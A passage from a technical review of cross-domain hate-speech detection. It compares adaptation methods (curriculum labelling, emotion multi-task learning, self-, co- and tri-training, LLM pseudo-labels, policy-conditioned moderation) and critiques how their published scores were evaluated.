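Curriculum labelling adds the model's own predictions on target posts to the training set, starting with the most confident. Ludwig and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 10.7%, but that figure compares the last row of their results table with the first. More than half of the gain came from the extra copies and balanced classes, which use no target text. Adaptation itself added 2.3 points. The model also gained 1.3 of those points on the third group, whose posts it had never seen, so part of the benefit was not specific to the new group.

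Adversarial training helped here, unlike in the tests between collections. That makes sense because the domains share their rules, platforms and annotators, and differ mostly in slurs and topics. A pretrained encoder might gain less from it, since its pretraining already covers many of those words.

The choice of training data mattered more than the method. The largest set of posts was about race, and a balanced classifier trained on it scored 0.52 on posts about religion and 0.51 on posts about sexual orientation. Classifiers trained and tested on the same topic scored lower, at 0.50 for religion and 0.46 for sexual orientation.

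In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) used nearly the same three groups from HateXplain but trained on two and tested on the third. Their framework adds three parts to an existing classifier. The first is a lexicon of 6,287 hateful and offensive words, which the model is rewarded for paying attention to. The second is a learned vector for each training group, which produces a separate summary of the post for that group. The third is a domain classifier, which estimates how much a post resembles those the model trained on. This estimate controls the weight of each group's predictions.

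Xi and Singh report an average gain of 2.4 points across eight classifiers. HateBERT rose from 0.557 to 0.563 on ethnicity, from 0.522 to 0.545 on religion and from 0.480 to 0.520 on sexual orientation. Each part of the framework alone gave HateBERT between half and about 80% of the full gain, so their effects largely overlap. Giving the lexicon too much weight lowered the scores because it includes words like "idiot", which are common in posts that aren't hateful. The framework also needs labeled posts from the new group. Xi and Singh tuned it on 20% of that group's posts, or roughly 190 to 780.

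### From open to veiled hate

Some hateful posts use slurs and direct insults, while others use sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on one style and tested them on the other. They assume that a post depends on its setting (such as the platform) and on the writer's motive, target and style, and that a classifier should judge it by the motive.

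The CADET method uses RoBERTa to turn a post into a vector and derives a separate representation of each of the four factors. The hate classifier receives only the motive representation. Several losses keep the factors apart, including a gradient reversal that removes information about the setting. A decoder rebuilds the post from all four representations so that they keep its content. CADET then switches the style from open to veiled, or the reverse, and penalises any change in the prediction. Without this penalty, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test.

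In transfer from open to veiled hate, CADET averaged an F1 of 0.815 over four collections, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier method and about 0.60 for plain RoBERTa. In the other direction, it averaged 0.91 according to the paper's table and 0.885 according to its text, which differ on one collection.

These are the largest gains of any method designed for abuse, but there are reasons for caution:

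- Training and test posts come from the same collection, so the labelling rules never change.
- The scores appear under the name macro F1 but match the F1 of a single class for several models. RoBERTa's 0.82 on one collection comes from a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.69, which means that it flagged practically everything.
- ShieldGemma, a moderation model, has identical scores in both directions on three of the four collections, although the test posts should differ.
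- A separate test used 375 open hate tweets that GPT-4 had rephrased as veiled ones. CADET scored 0.76 and HateBERT 0.56, but Zhao and colleagues left the harmless rephrasings out of the scoring, so the test could not penalise a classifier for flagging too much.

### How much of the loss the methods recover

The table gives the gain from adaptation as a share of the drop in score from transfer, which makes a gain of 2 or 3 points easier to judge. The drop is the difference between the scores of a classifier trained on the target domain and one transferred without adaptation. Scores are average macro F1 in percent, and the row for tweet collections excludes transfers into HatEval.

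| Test | Not adapted | Adapted | Trained on target | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words on target, between tweet collections (Bose and colleagues, 2021) | 64.5 | 67.4 | 89.7 | 12% |
| Curriculum labelling, new groups (Ludwig and colleagues) | 47.5 | 49.8 | 51.3 | about 60% |
| Three-part framework on BERT, new groups (Xi and Singh) | 50.1 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 34% |
| Three-part framework on HateBERT, new groups (Xi and Singh) | 52.0 | 54.3 | 63.9 | 19% |

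The 60% is a modest result, because the original loss was under 4 points and the classifier was weak even on familiar groups. Most of the loss remains when a classifier is transferred between collections with different rules, and the penalty on source words does little to reduce it. Its best score on Waseem was 72.2, with HatEval as the source, while HateBERT trained on Waseem itself scored 85.5 in the 2021 study.

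*Self-Train, Then Buy*, a retest from November 2026, reports similar results for BERT. Average ROC AUC rose from 0.672 without adaptation to 0.711 after masked language modelling on target text and 0.715 with UDALM. Training on the two other collections together, with no adaptation to the target, did better than both, at 0.731. Fine-tuning on 2,000 human-labelled target posts gave 0.891, and labels from a language model, with no human target labels, gave 0.861.

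## Sentiment and emotion data as training signal for abuse detection

Adaptation methods developed on product reviews did poorly at adapting classifiers from one collection of tweets to another. Those results don't test whether a classifier can learn something about abuse from sentiment data, which consists of texts labeled as praise or complaint, or with an emotion such as anger. The data could help even if the methods don't, because its usefulness depends on what its labels have in common with abuse labels.

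### Negative texts and abusive texts

Sentiment and emotion labels overlap with abuse labels. In *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech*, Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues (2021) point out that hate speech usually expresses a negative opinion and that its writers are angry or pretend to be. Sentiment labels are also far easier to get than abuse labels.

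A hypothetical forum illustrates how well negative sentiment identifies abuse. Of 1,000 comments, 50 are abusive, and 45 of those are negative in tone. Of the 950 harmless comments, 285 are also negative, because people complain about everyday things. Flagging every negative comment catches 90% of the abuse and has a ROC AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. But only 45 of the 330 flagged comments are abusive, a precision of 14%.

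Abusive text can also sound positive, as in a comment that women have a natural gift for housework. In HASOC, a series of competitions on hateful and offensive posts, BERT missed an insult that began "Don't want to be rude but you're just not very bright". It also wrongly flagged "Sad watching the UK making a total arse of itself", which is negative but harmless.

In the invented forum, the sentiment label and the abuse label differ on 290 of the 1,000 comments. Treating "negative" and "abusive" as the same label would therefore make λ, the ideal joint error, at least 0.29, so sentiment data has to be used less directly.

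### Turning complaints into synthetic hate speech

Sarwar and Murdock (2022), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, keep the frame of a negative sentence and replace its content. They illustrate the method with harmless words:

1. Take the hateful source tweets and mark every word that appears in Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate terms. In "The problem with Honda CRVs is that they are boring", the marked words would be "Honda", "CRVs" and "boring".
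2. Train a tagger on these tweets to recognise such words from their spelling and context.
3. Run the tagger on unlabelled target texts. From "Bananas are very yucky!" it collects "bananas" and "yucky" as target terms.
4. Run it on 800,000 tweets labelled negative because of their emojis, and blank out the words it marks. "I hate Sundays – they are so dull" becomes "I hate … – they are so …".
5. Rank these frames by how similar their remaining words are to the target texts. Take the top 10,000 with at least two gaps, fill the gaps with random target terms, and label the results as hate. One result is "I hate bananas – they are so yucky".
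6. Take the top 10,000 frames with at most one gap, fill them in the same way, and label them as not hate.
7. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled source tweets plus the 20,000 synthetic ones.

The two-gap rule reflects the idea that hate speech needs both a target and an insult. The rule is crude. One of Sarwar and Murdock's "hate" frames is a complaint about having to register late for something, and they acknowledge that the rule will do poorly on implicit hate.

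The source was the collection that Arango and colleagues had put together from Waseem's and Davidson's tweets. The targets were HatEval, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and HASOC, whose English posts are often mixed with Hindi. Each cell gives ROC AUC without the synthetic tweets, then with them, averaged over ten runs:

| Target | Character-based network | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
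| HatEval | 0.591 / 0.646 | 0.674 / 0.729 | 0.675 / 0.697 |
| Stormfront | 0.628 / 0.613 | 0.514 / 0.660 | 0.758 / 0.786 |
| HASOC | 0.519 / 0.514 | 0.510 / 0.533 | 0.525 / 0.526 |

The average gain is 0.034, and most of it comes from the LSTM. F1 on the hateful class rose in all nine cases, but F1 is misleading here. On HASOC, BERT's recall rose from 0.254 to 0.851 and its F1 from 0.234 to 0.331 because it flagged 82% of posts instead of 23%. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.330. The headline recall gain of up to 278% also comes from HASOC, where no version of the classifier ranked posts much better than chance.

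For comparison, Sarwar and Murdock ran an adversarial method built for sentiment, which had an AUC of 0.699 on HatEval, 0.651 on Stormfront and 0.548 on HASOC. The LSTM with synthetic tweets had a higher AUC on HatEval and Stormfront but a lower one on HASOC.

The improvement more likely came from the target vocabulary than from negative sentiment. Both synthetic classes come from negative tweets, so negativity can't help the classifier distinguish them. Sarwar and Murdock didn't test neutral or positive frames, which would have settled this. They did find that real tweets work nearly as well. Lifting Arango and colleagues' limit on tweets per user in the Waseem data raised the LSTM's AUC on HatEval from 0.674 to 0.716, about three quarters of the gain from the synthetic tweets.

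### Emotion words as features

A simpler option is to give the classifier sentiment or emotion features as input. Cheng (2022) combined sentiment features with BERT in *Leverage Fusion of Sentiment Features and Bert-based Approach to Improve Hate Speech*. Markov, Ljubešić and colleagues (2021) tested emotion features across domains in *Exploring Stylometric and Emotion-Based Features for Multilingual Cross-Domain Hate Speech Detection*.

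They replaced most words with their part of speech, and kept only grammatical words such as "on" and words from a lexicon that links 14,182 words to emotions. "Mental illness on parade" becomes "ADJ illness on parade", plus the number of emotion words (two) and the emotions linked to them, such as fear and sadness. A linear classifier then trained on Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people. The English test set was HASOC, and the Dutch one was cyberbullying posts from the website Ask.fm. These are macro F1 scores:

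| Classifier | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all words | 56.6 | 66.3 |
| Linear, parts of speech and grammatical words | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| Same, with emotion features | 57.7 | 69.5 |
| Multilingual BERT | 59.1 | 70.2 |
| Majority vote of the emotion classifier, BERT and a convolutional network | 60.2 | 72.5 |

The emotion classifier beat the classifier that used all words in both new domains, although it was slightly worse on the original Facebook comments. It also made different mistakes from BERT. For each of the two, Markov and colleagues examined a sample of 50 hateful English posts that the other had missed. Implicit hate, mostly accusations, made up 28% of the emotion classifier's sample and 2% of BERT's.

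However, the emotion lexicon seems to have helped mainly by identifying words worth keeping, such as "disgusting" and "invasion". In cross-validation on the English comments, keeping the emotion words raised F1 from 67.4 to 74.0, while adding the number of these words and the emotions associated with them raised it only to 74.6.

### Learning two tasks at once

Joint training, or multi-task learning, uses one encoder for two tasks. Each task has its own labelled texts and its own output layer, so a text can be negative without being abusive. The training objective is

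loss = (1 − β) × abuse loss + β × emotion loss

Both losses adjust the shared encoder, and β sets how much the emotion task counts. Suppose "pathetic" is rare in the abuse data and common in the emotion data. For one encoder weight that affects how the network represents this word, let the gradient be −0.02 from the abuse loss and −0.5 from the emotion loss (invented numbers). With β at 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.068, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the emotion task. The abuse classifier then has a better representation of "pathetic" than its own data could have produced.

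Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, used about 11,000 tweets labelled with 11 emotions, and found that a β of 0.1 worked best. They tried three designs built from LSTMs. In the first, both tasks share one encoder. The second adds a private encoder for abuse and sums the outputs of the two. The third weights the private encoder 0.9 and the shared one 0.1. These are macro F1 scores from tenfold cross-validation:

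| Training | OffensEval | Waseem |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse labels only | 74.40 | 78.33 |
| One shared encoder | 74.51 | 77.90 |
| Private and shared encoders, summed | 74.97 | 79.02 |
| Private and shared encoders, weighted | 76.03 | 79.55 |
| Weighted design, trained on emotion first and then on abuse | 74.67 | 79.07 |

The best design gained 1.6 points on one collection and 1.2 on the other, both statistically significant. Sharing an encoder gained 0.1 points on one collection and lost 0.4 on the other. The best design has two encoders where the baseline has one, and the study doesn't report a two-encoder network trained on abuse alone, so the extra capacity may explain part of the gain. Each test used abuse data from the same collection for training and evaluation.

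### Emotion data and transfer between collections

In *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, Hong and Gauch (2023) tested whether emotion data helps abuse classifiers transfer to other collections. They fine-tuned BERT on one of six abuse collections together with GoEmotions, about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or neutral. In a second version, they merged these labels into six basic emotions. They tested each classifier on the other five collections and averaged F1 over three runs. The averages below are calculated from the individual results because some of the published averages don't match them.

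| Trained on | No emotion data | 28 emotion labels | Six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta (Twitter) | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 0.701 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
| Offensive Reddit | 0.617 | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Razavi (mixed) | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 0.551 | 0.586 | 0.593 |
| Average | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.686 |

Hong and Gauch report relative gains of up to 18.1% for a single transfer and up to 8.5% for the average of one source. The largest single gain was from Founta to Kumar, where F1 rose from 0.470 to 0.556. The largest average gain for one source was 5.7 points, for Kumar. The average gain with six emotions was 3.7 points, and both versions improved all 30 transfers.

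Hong and Gauch report only F1, which weakens this result. They balanced the classes in every collection. If the test sets are balanced too, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than BERT's average without emotion data and only 0.019 below its best average with it. A classifier that flags too few texts in a new domain can therefore gain F1 just by flagging more, as BERT did on HASOC. Precision, recall or AUC would show whether that happened.

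### Is it the sentiment?

A good test would compare the emotion task with some other task on a similar amount of similar text, such as sorting Reddit comments by topic. None of these studies ran one. The nearest thing to it is the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, who added three tasks to BERT separately and together: sentiment, emotion, and identifying whom an offensive tweet is aimed at. The last uses OLID, so it brings in more tweets from an abuse collection. These are macro F1 scores on HASOC:

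| Extra task | 2019 test | 2021 development set | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| Sentiment | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| Emotion | 0.787 | 0.807 | 0.771 |
| Target of the offence | 0.788 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| All three | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.795 |

Sentiment alone made practically no difference. Emotion and target identification each raised the score by about a point on the first two sets but lowered it on the third. Combining all three helped every time, but by only half a point on the final test set, which has 1,281 tweets and so a margin of error of about 2 points. The 2019 emotion score is also biased upward, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried six emotion collections on the 2019 test set and kept the best. The six scores ranged from 0.771 to 0.787, and the best collection has "hate" among its labels.

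Extra text about abuse also helps. Hong and Gauch repeated their experiment with fBERT, an encoder with further training on offensive language. Three of its baseline scores with Kumar as the source are identical to those in the Kaggle row, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to exclude Kumar as a source. Over the other 25 transfers, BERT averaged 0.646, fBERT 0.669, BERT with six emotions 0.679, and fBERT with six emotions 0.696. Emotion data therefore raised BERT's average by 0.033, slightly more than the 0.023 from offensive text. Using both raised it by 0.050, nearly the sum of the two gains, so emotion data may provide information that offensive text does not.

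Polarity, the difference between positive and negative sentiment, most likely adds almost nothing to an encoder already trained on abuse labels. Emotion labels add a few points at most, and any extra labelled posts in a similar style would probably produce some of that gain.

Recent work has mostly focused on stronger models and more hate-speech data. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning encoders derived from large language models gave the best results so far on transfer between collections of implicit hate. Larger models transferred better. The largest gains required training the whole encoder. Training only a classifier on top of it lowered one model's score by less than 2 points within a collection but by up to 7 points across collections. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) tuned a language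 model on many hate-speech tasks at once. The tuned model matched and often beat the best encoders, and it also transferred to other hate-speech tasks.

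## Predicted labels: self-training and large language models

A model can predict labels for unlabelled target text, and these pseudo-labels can then be used as training data. Ludwig and colleagues did this on HateXplain with curriculum labelling, a variant of self-training in which the classifier labels posts for its own later training. Self-training predates neural text classifiers. Newer studies often get the labels from a large language model instead.

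### Self-training

The basic version has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source texts.
2. Run it on the unlabelled target texts.
3. Add the target texts with the most confident predictions to the training set, using the predicted labels.
4. Retrain, and repeat until no confident predictions remain.

Suppose a classifier trained on kitchen reviews gives "excellent" a large positive weight, so it confidently labels the book review "An excellent page-turner" as positive. After retraining with this predicted label, it also gives "page-turner" a positive weight and can recognise praise in book reviews that share no words with kitchen reviews.

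Mistakes spread in the same way. The classifier trained on electronics reviews gave "A lightweight plot and wooden acting" a 0.86 probability of being praise, because "lightweight" is praise for a laptop. If the confidence threshold is 0.85, this review joins the training set as praise, and retraining raises the weights of "wooden" and "acting". Suppose, for illustration, that each rises from 0 to 0.6. A review that complains only about wooden acting then goes from a 0.50 to a 0.77 probability of being praise, although it doesn't contain "lightweight". Another round could push that probability over the threshold, and the review's other words would then also gain positive weights.

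Self-training cannot correct this, because the only labels for film reviews are the classifier's own. Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, call this the method's main drawback and say a change of domain makes it worse. They also note that a neural network's probabilities are unreliable as absolute values, though their ranking is more reliable. They therefore added a fixed number of the texts the classifier was most confident about after each pass through the data, which worked better than using a confidence threshold.

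Training on predicted labels can greatly reduce accuracy if nothing limits their use. In *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification*, He, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the predicted label of every target review, however uncertain the prediction. On Amazon reviews with positive, negative and neutral labels, it was far less accurate than a network trained on the source alone. They also tried entropy minimisation, which trains the network to be confident about each target text, whichever class it chooses. A network can do this by giving every text the same label with complete certainty. Accuracy with this method was below 0.4, close to guessing among three classes.

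Both techniques helped once He and colleagues added a loss that made the average source and target vectors similar. On the 12 domain pairs of the original benchmark, accuracy averaged 79.4% without adaptation, 79.7% with alignment alone and 82.0% with alignment and both techniques. He and colleagues conclude that alignment is essential, but the lack of a confidence filter may also explain why the techniques failed without alignment. The researchers chose the loss weights using target labels from one domain pair, so the setup was not fully unsupervised. Adaptation generally worked less well when the unlabelled reviews had their natural mix, about three quarters or more positive, than when the classes were balanced.

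### Co-training

Chen, Weinberger and Blitzer (2011), in *Co-Training for Domain Adaptation*, added two safeguards to self-training with a linear classifier on words and word pairs.

The first is a penalty on features that behave differently in the training set and the unlabelled target set. For each feature, they calculate its correlation with the label in the training set, ρ_L, and its correlation with the predicted label in the unlabelled set, ρ_U. The training loss then includes

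γ × Σ (1 − ρ_L ρ_U) |w|

where the sum covers all features, w is a feature's weight, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With invented numbers, "excellent" might have correlations of 0.5 and 0.4, which give a factor of 0.8. "Must read" signals praise for books but rarely appears in DVD reviews, so its correlation there is about 0 and its factor is 1. A word with correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 has a factor of 1.09, so using it costs the most.

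The penalty starts strong and weakens by about 9% in each round. At first, the classifier has to rely on features that work in both sets. As target texts enter the training set, features that never occurred in the source become consistent across the two sets, and the classifier starts to use them. The check is imperfect because ρ_U depends on predicted labels. If "lightweight" makes the classifier label a film review as praise, the word will appear to signal praise in film reviews too.

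The other safeguard, co-training, addresses a weakness of self-training. The texts a classifier labels most confidently are usually ones it already handles well, so it learns little from them. Co-training uses two classifiers and adds a text to the training set when exactly one of them is confident about it. The classifiers must rely on different evidence, so Chen and colleagues divide the features between the two automatically, with no feature having a nonzero weight in both. One classifier might use "excellent" and the other "page-turner". The first is confident that "An excellent page-turner" is praise, and the second learns from that label that "page-turner" is positive.

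Adding self-training to logistic regression, then the penalty, then co-training lowered the average error on the 12 Amazon pairs at each step. The full method, CODA, did best in 65 of 84 comparisons, which covered the 12 pairs with seven amounts of labelled target text, from 0 to 1,600 reviews. Its advantage was largest with few target labels. With 1,600, logistic regression on the pooled source and target reviews did about as well. Daumé's feature augmentation, one of the competing methods, did not significantly outperform the baselines on these reviews.

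### Tri-training

Tri-training, which Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ming Li published in 2005, trains three classifiers, each on a different random sample of the labelled source texts, drawn with replacement. If two of them agree on the label of a target text, that text joins the third classifier's training set with the agreed label, so no classifier trains on labels that it alone produced. All three retrain in this way until they stop changing, and a majority vote decides the final labels.

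Ruder and Plank tested whether such old methods could still compete with newer neural ones. They used a network with one hidden layer, 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. These are average accuracies over the 12 Amazon pairs, with the figures for domain-adversarial training and asymmetric tri-training taken from an earlier paper:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 76.1% |
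| Domain-adversarial training | 76.3% |
| Self-training | 77.4% |
| Tri-training, adding only texts where the third classifier disagrees | 77.6% |
| Asymmetric tri-training (2017) | 78.4% |
| Tri-training (2005) | 79.1% |
| Multi-task tri-training | 79.2% |

Tri-training, a method from 2005, beat the neural methods of 2016 and 2017. Ruder and Plank's own version, multi-task tri-training, saves time and memory by using one shared network with three output layers. A penalty discourages two of these layers from relying on the same features, and the third trains only on target texts with predicted labels. This version trained five to six times faster than ordinary tri-training but was only 0.1 points more accurate. Both versions used 200 labelled target reviews for validation, and both were far less accurate than BERT later was without adaptation.

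Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three learned from the same source labels. If all three learned that "lightweight" is praise, two of them will agree on the wrong label and pass it to the third. Ruder and Plank's results on part-of-speech tagging fit this. On words that were missing from the source, tri-training was more accurate than the source-only tagger in three of five kinds of web text. On words that appeared in the source but never with the correct tag, it was less accurate in all five. Self-training did not help with tagging.

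### Self-training between hate-speech collections

In November 2026, Gal Shubeli, Dan Vilenchik and Tal Golan of Ben-Gurion University published *Self-Train, Then Buy*, the most detailed test of predicted labels for abuse detection. For each of the six transfers among the Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain datasets, they took a BERT model trained on the source dataset and adapted it using 2,671 to 5,000 unlabelled target posts.

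For self-training, they kept posts whose predicted label had a probability of at least 0.85, fine-tuned BERT on those posts, and repeated this up to six times. Average ROC AUC over the six transfers fell from 0.672 to 0.647. That average includes two transfers from HatEval in which no post reached the threshold, so the classifier did not change. Over the other four, the average fell from 0.665 to 0.627, although one of them improved.

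Four older methods that use no target labels did better than this. Tri-training averaged 0.703, while continued masked language modelling, UDALM and training on both of the other collections averaged between 0.711 and 0.731. Training on both collections did best, and more data was not the only reason, since it still scored 0.725 when the pooled data was cut to the size of the largest single source.

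The effect of tri-training varied widely between dataset pairs. It raised the AUC from 0.703 to 0.855 for transfer from HatEval to Davidson, but lowered it from 0.655 to 0.606 for transfer from HateXplain to HatEval. About half of its average gain came from averaging the predictions of three classifiers, before any of them had trained on a target post.

### Replacing the weak labeller

All these methods take their labels from classifiers that learned from the source. Shubeli and colleagues then took labels from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. They asked it whether each post was hate speech, using ten wordings of the question and the same two labelled example posts from outside the three collections. The model had to answer 0 or 1, and they averaged the probabilities it assigned to each digit over the ten wordings instead of having it write an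 answer.

This score ranks the posts directly. It can also provide training labels for BERT, which takes much less compute to run on every new post. Shubeli and colleagues kept the posts for which Llama gave one answer a probability of at least 0.85, and fine-tuned the source-trained BERT once on Llama's labels for them. Training a small model on a larger model's outputs is called distillation. They also trained BERT on a mixture of Llama's labels and up to 2,000 human labels, using the human label when a post had both.

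These are the ROC AUCs, averaged over three runs wherever training was repeated:

| Transfer | BERT, source only | BERT, self-training | Llama, prompted | BERT, Llama's labels | BERT, best mix with 2,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson to HatEval | 0.704 | 0.635 | 0.799 | 0.771 | 0.871 |
| HatEval to Davidson | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Davidson to HateXplain | 0.690 | 0.715 | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
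| HateXplain to Davidson | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.971 |
| HatEval to HateXplain | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.899 |
| HateXplain to HatEval | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.914 |

Training BERT on Llama's labels raised its average AUC by 0.189, more than three times the gain from the best older method. BERT did better than Llama on Davidson, where few of Llama's confident labels were wrong. Using Llama only to choose which of BERT's own predictions to trust gave an AUC of 0.778, so most of the benefit came from the labels themselves.

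Human labels were most useful in addition to Llama's labels when there were few of them:

| BERT's training labels from the target | 200 human labels | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for random posts | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| Llama's labels, and human labels for random posts | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Llama's labels, and human labels for the posts Llama was least sure about | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
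| Best combination for each transfer | 0.869 | 0.894 | 0.914 |

With 200 human labels, adding Llama's labels raised the AUC by 0.100. With 2,000 human labels, the gain was 0.008, so a team that can collect that many has little need for Llama's. The choice of posts for people to label mattered less, though it sometimes reduced the number of labels needed. In both transfers into HateXplain, BERT needed 800 human labels to overtake Llama when people labelled the posts on which Llama's confidence was lowest. When they labelled random posts, it needed 1,200 in one transfer and 1,600 in the other.

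### Problems with Llama's labels

The best average, 0.914, is too optimistic because Shubeli and colleagues picked the best combination for each transfer after seeing its test score. The best single rule applied to every transfer reached 0.906. Under that rule, people labeled the posts on which BERT and Llama disagreed most.

The main experiment drew its training and test posts from HatEval's released training data, and the results also changed on HatEval's official test set. Llama's AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.763, but the mixture that Shubeli and colleagues tried there scored only 0.657 and 0.683 with 2,000 human labels, and never exceeded Llama's AUC. This is probably because certain hashtags and terms are known to go with the hate label at different rates in the two official sets, so the 2,000 human labels came from a slightly different domain.

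Llama's training data may also have included the test posts. Those data are not public, so the overlap can only be checked for models such as OLMo, a family of fully open language models. Between 34% and 60% of the test posts in each collection appear in OLMo's pretraining data, either whole or as a run of 13 words. This overlap doesn't prove that a model memorised the labels. Shubeli and colleagues also tested the models on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about groups of people, after removing statements that matched OLMo's pretraining data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.870 and Llama 0.915, so the high scores don't depend on overlap with OLMo's data, although Llama may have trained on ToxiGen. The best mixtures averaged 0.862 with Llama's labels and 2,000 human ones, so prompting Llama directly worked better than any BERT trained on its labels.

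The most serious weakness of Llama's labels is their error rate. Among the labels that passed the confidence filter, 7.3% were wrong on Davidson, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of the errors were harmless posts that Llama marked as hate. Llama ranks HateXplain posts well, with an AUC of 0.877, so its main problem is the threshold at which it marks a post as hate.

Part of that problem comes from the question, which led Llama to apply a broader definition of hate than the one used to score it. Nearly all ten wordings cover "offensive" as well as hateful content, and one defines hate speech as "hateful or offensive language". Shubeli and colleagues dropped HateXplain posts whose majority label was offensive and counted as hate only those with a majority vote for hate. They counted posts with no majority as not hate. Three annotators chose among three labels, so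 each of those posts had one vote for hate and one for offensive.

Training on a weak model's labels can be worse than not using them. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an average AUC of 0.654 on the three main collections, and 41% of its confident labels were wrong. On ToxiGen its AUC was 0.357, below chance, and training on its labels lowered BERT's AUC from 0.632 to 0.371. A small labelled sample from the target domain is enough to detect a failure this large.

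### Fine-tuning the language model

A language model can also learn directly from labelled source text. Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, trained classifiers on the outputs of LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B and tested them across nine hate-speech collections. Their best transferred classifier for each target collection had an F1 between 0.952 and 1.

These scores are not believable for labels on which people often disagree. Reviewers objected to overlap between training and test sets, and the fine-tuned models had trained on 1,000 labelled texts from each of the nine collections, including the target. That does not explain the near-perfect scores of the models without fine-tuning, though the pretraining data for some of them may have included the collections. Nasir and colleagues could not reproduce their own results three months later, which they attribute to incompatible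 software versions. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* found that larger encoders transfer better, which is more reliable evidence that fine-tuned language models can help.

### Putting the definition in the prompt

A prompt can also state the target's definition of harm. Unlabelled target posts show what people write but not which posts the target's annotators would call hateful. A written definition supplies some of that information without any labelled examples.

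*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as a formula. The model's input is an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C joined into one text, and the model estimates the probability that C violates P. The policy is therefore part of the input rather than fixed in the classifier's weights.

When two sets of rules disagree about 150 of 1,000 posts, the ideal joint error λ is at least 0.15 for classifiers that read only the post. A classifier that also reads the rules can give the same post a different label under each set and be right under both, so the concept shift between the two sets becomes a change in the input.

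However, the written rules have to match what the annotators did. The rules would not show that annotators misread African American English, as happened with Davidson's tweets, or that they disagreed about a third of the posts.

Early evidence on definitions in prompts was mixed. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research, platform policies, official documents and chatbots, and split them into 14 elements, such as the target of the attack, a list of protected characteristics, and whether hate can be implicit. They combined the elements into definitions that used the same wording for shared parts, and put these definitions into prompts for three fairly small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL.

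The definition affected the scores, but its effect varied by model and collection. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced the number of missed hateful posts and sometimes the number of false alarms. The three test collections had broadly similar definitions of hate, so this experiment didn't test whether a model can switch between conflicting definitions.

### Models that read a written policy

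Newer models make better use of detailed rules. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 text posts, some with images, from the social network Bluesky and labelled them under its policy. They gave several models different amounts of that policy: short descriptions of the labels (242 words), the principles behind them (1,574 words), and detailed rules and exceptions (1,198 words).

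When given only the label descriptions, models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did, the same kind of error that Llama made on HateXplain. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The table gives results with the whole policy. The first three columns of scores are for 1,000 random posts, and the last is for 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had moderated but that it had left alone:

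| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on similar posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open weights) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky's system has a zero in the last column because of how Majumdar and colleagues chose those posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts, about 27, broke the rules, so Gemini's recall of 0.67 means it found about 18 of them. The differences between models on random posts are therefore uncertain, but the gap between them and Bluesky's system is large. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 already have successors.

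Examples of past decisions worked about as well as the written policy. On random posts, Gemini scored 0.59 with the best choice of examples and 0.60 with the policy, but the examples roughly tripled its running time and cost. They made open-weight models more than six times slower.

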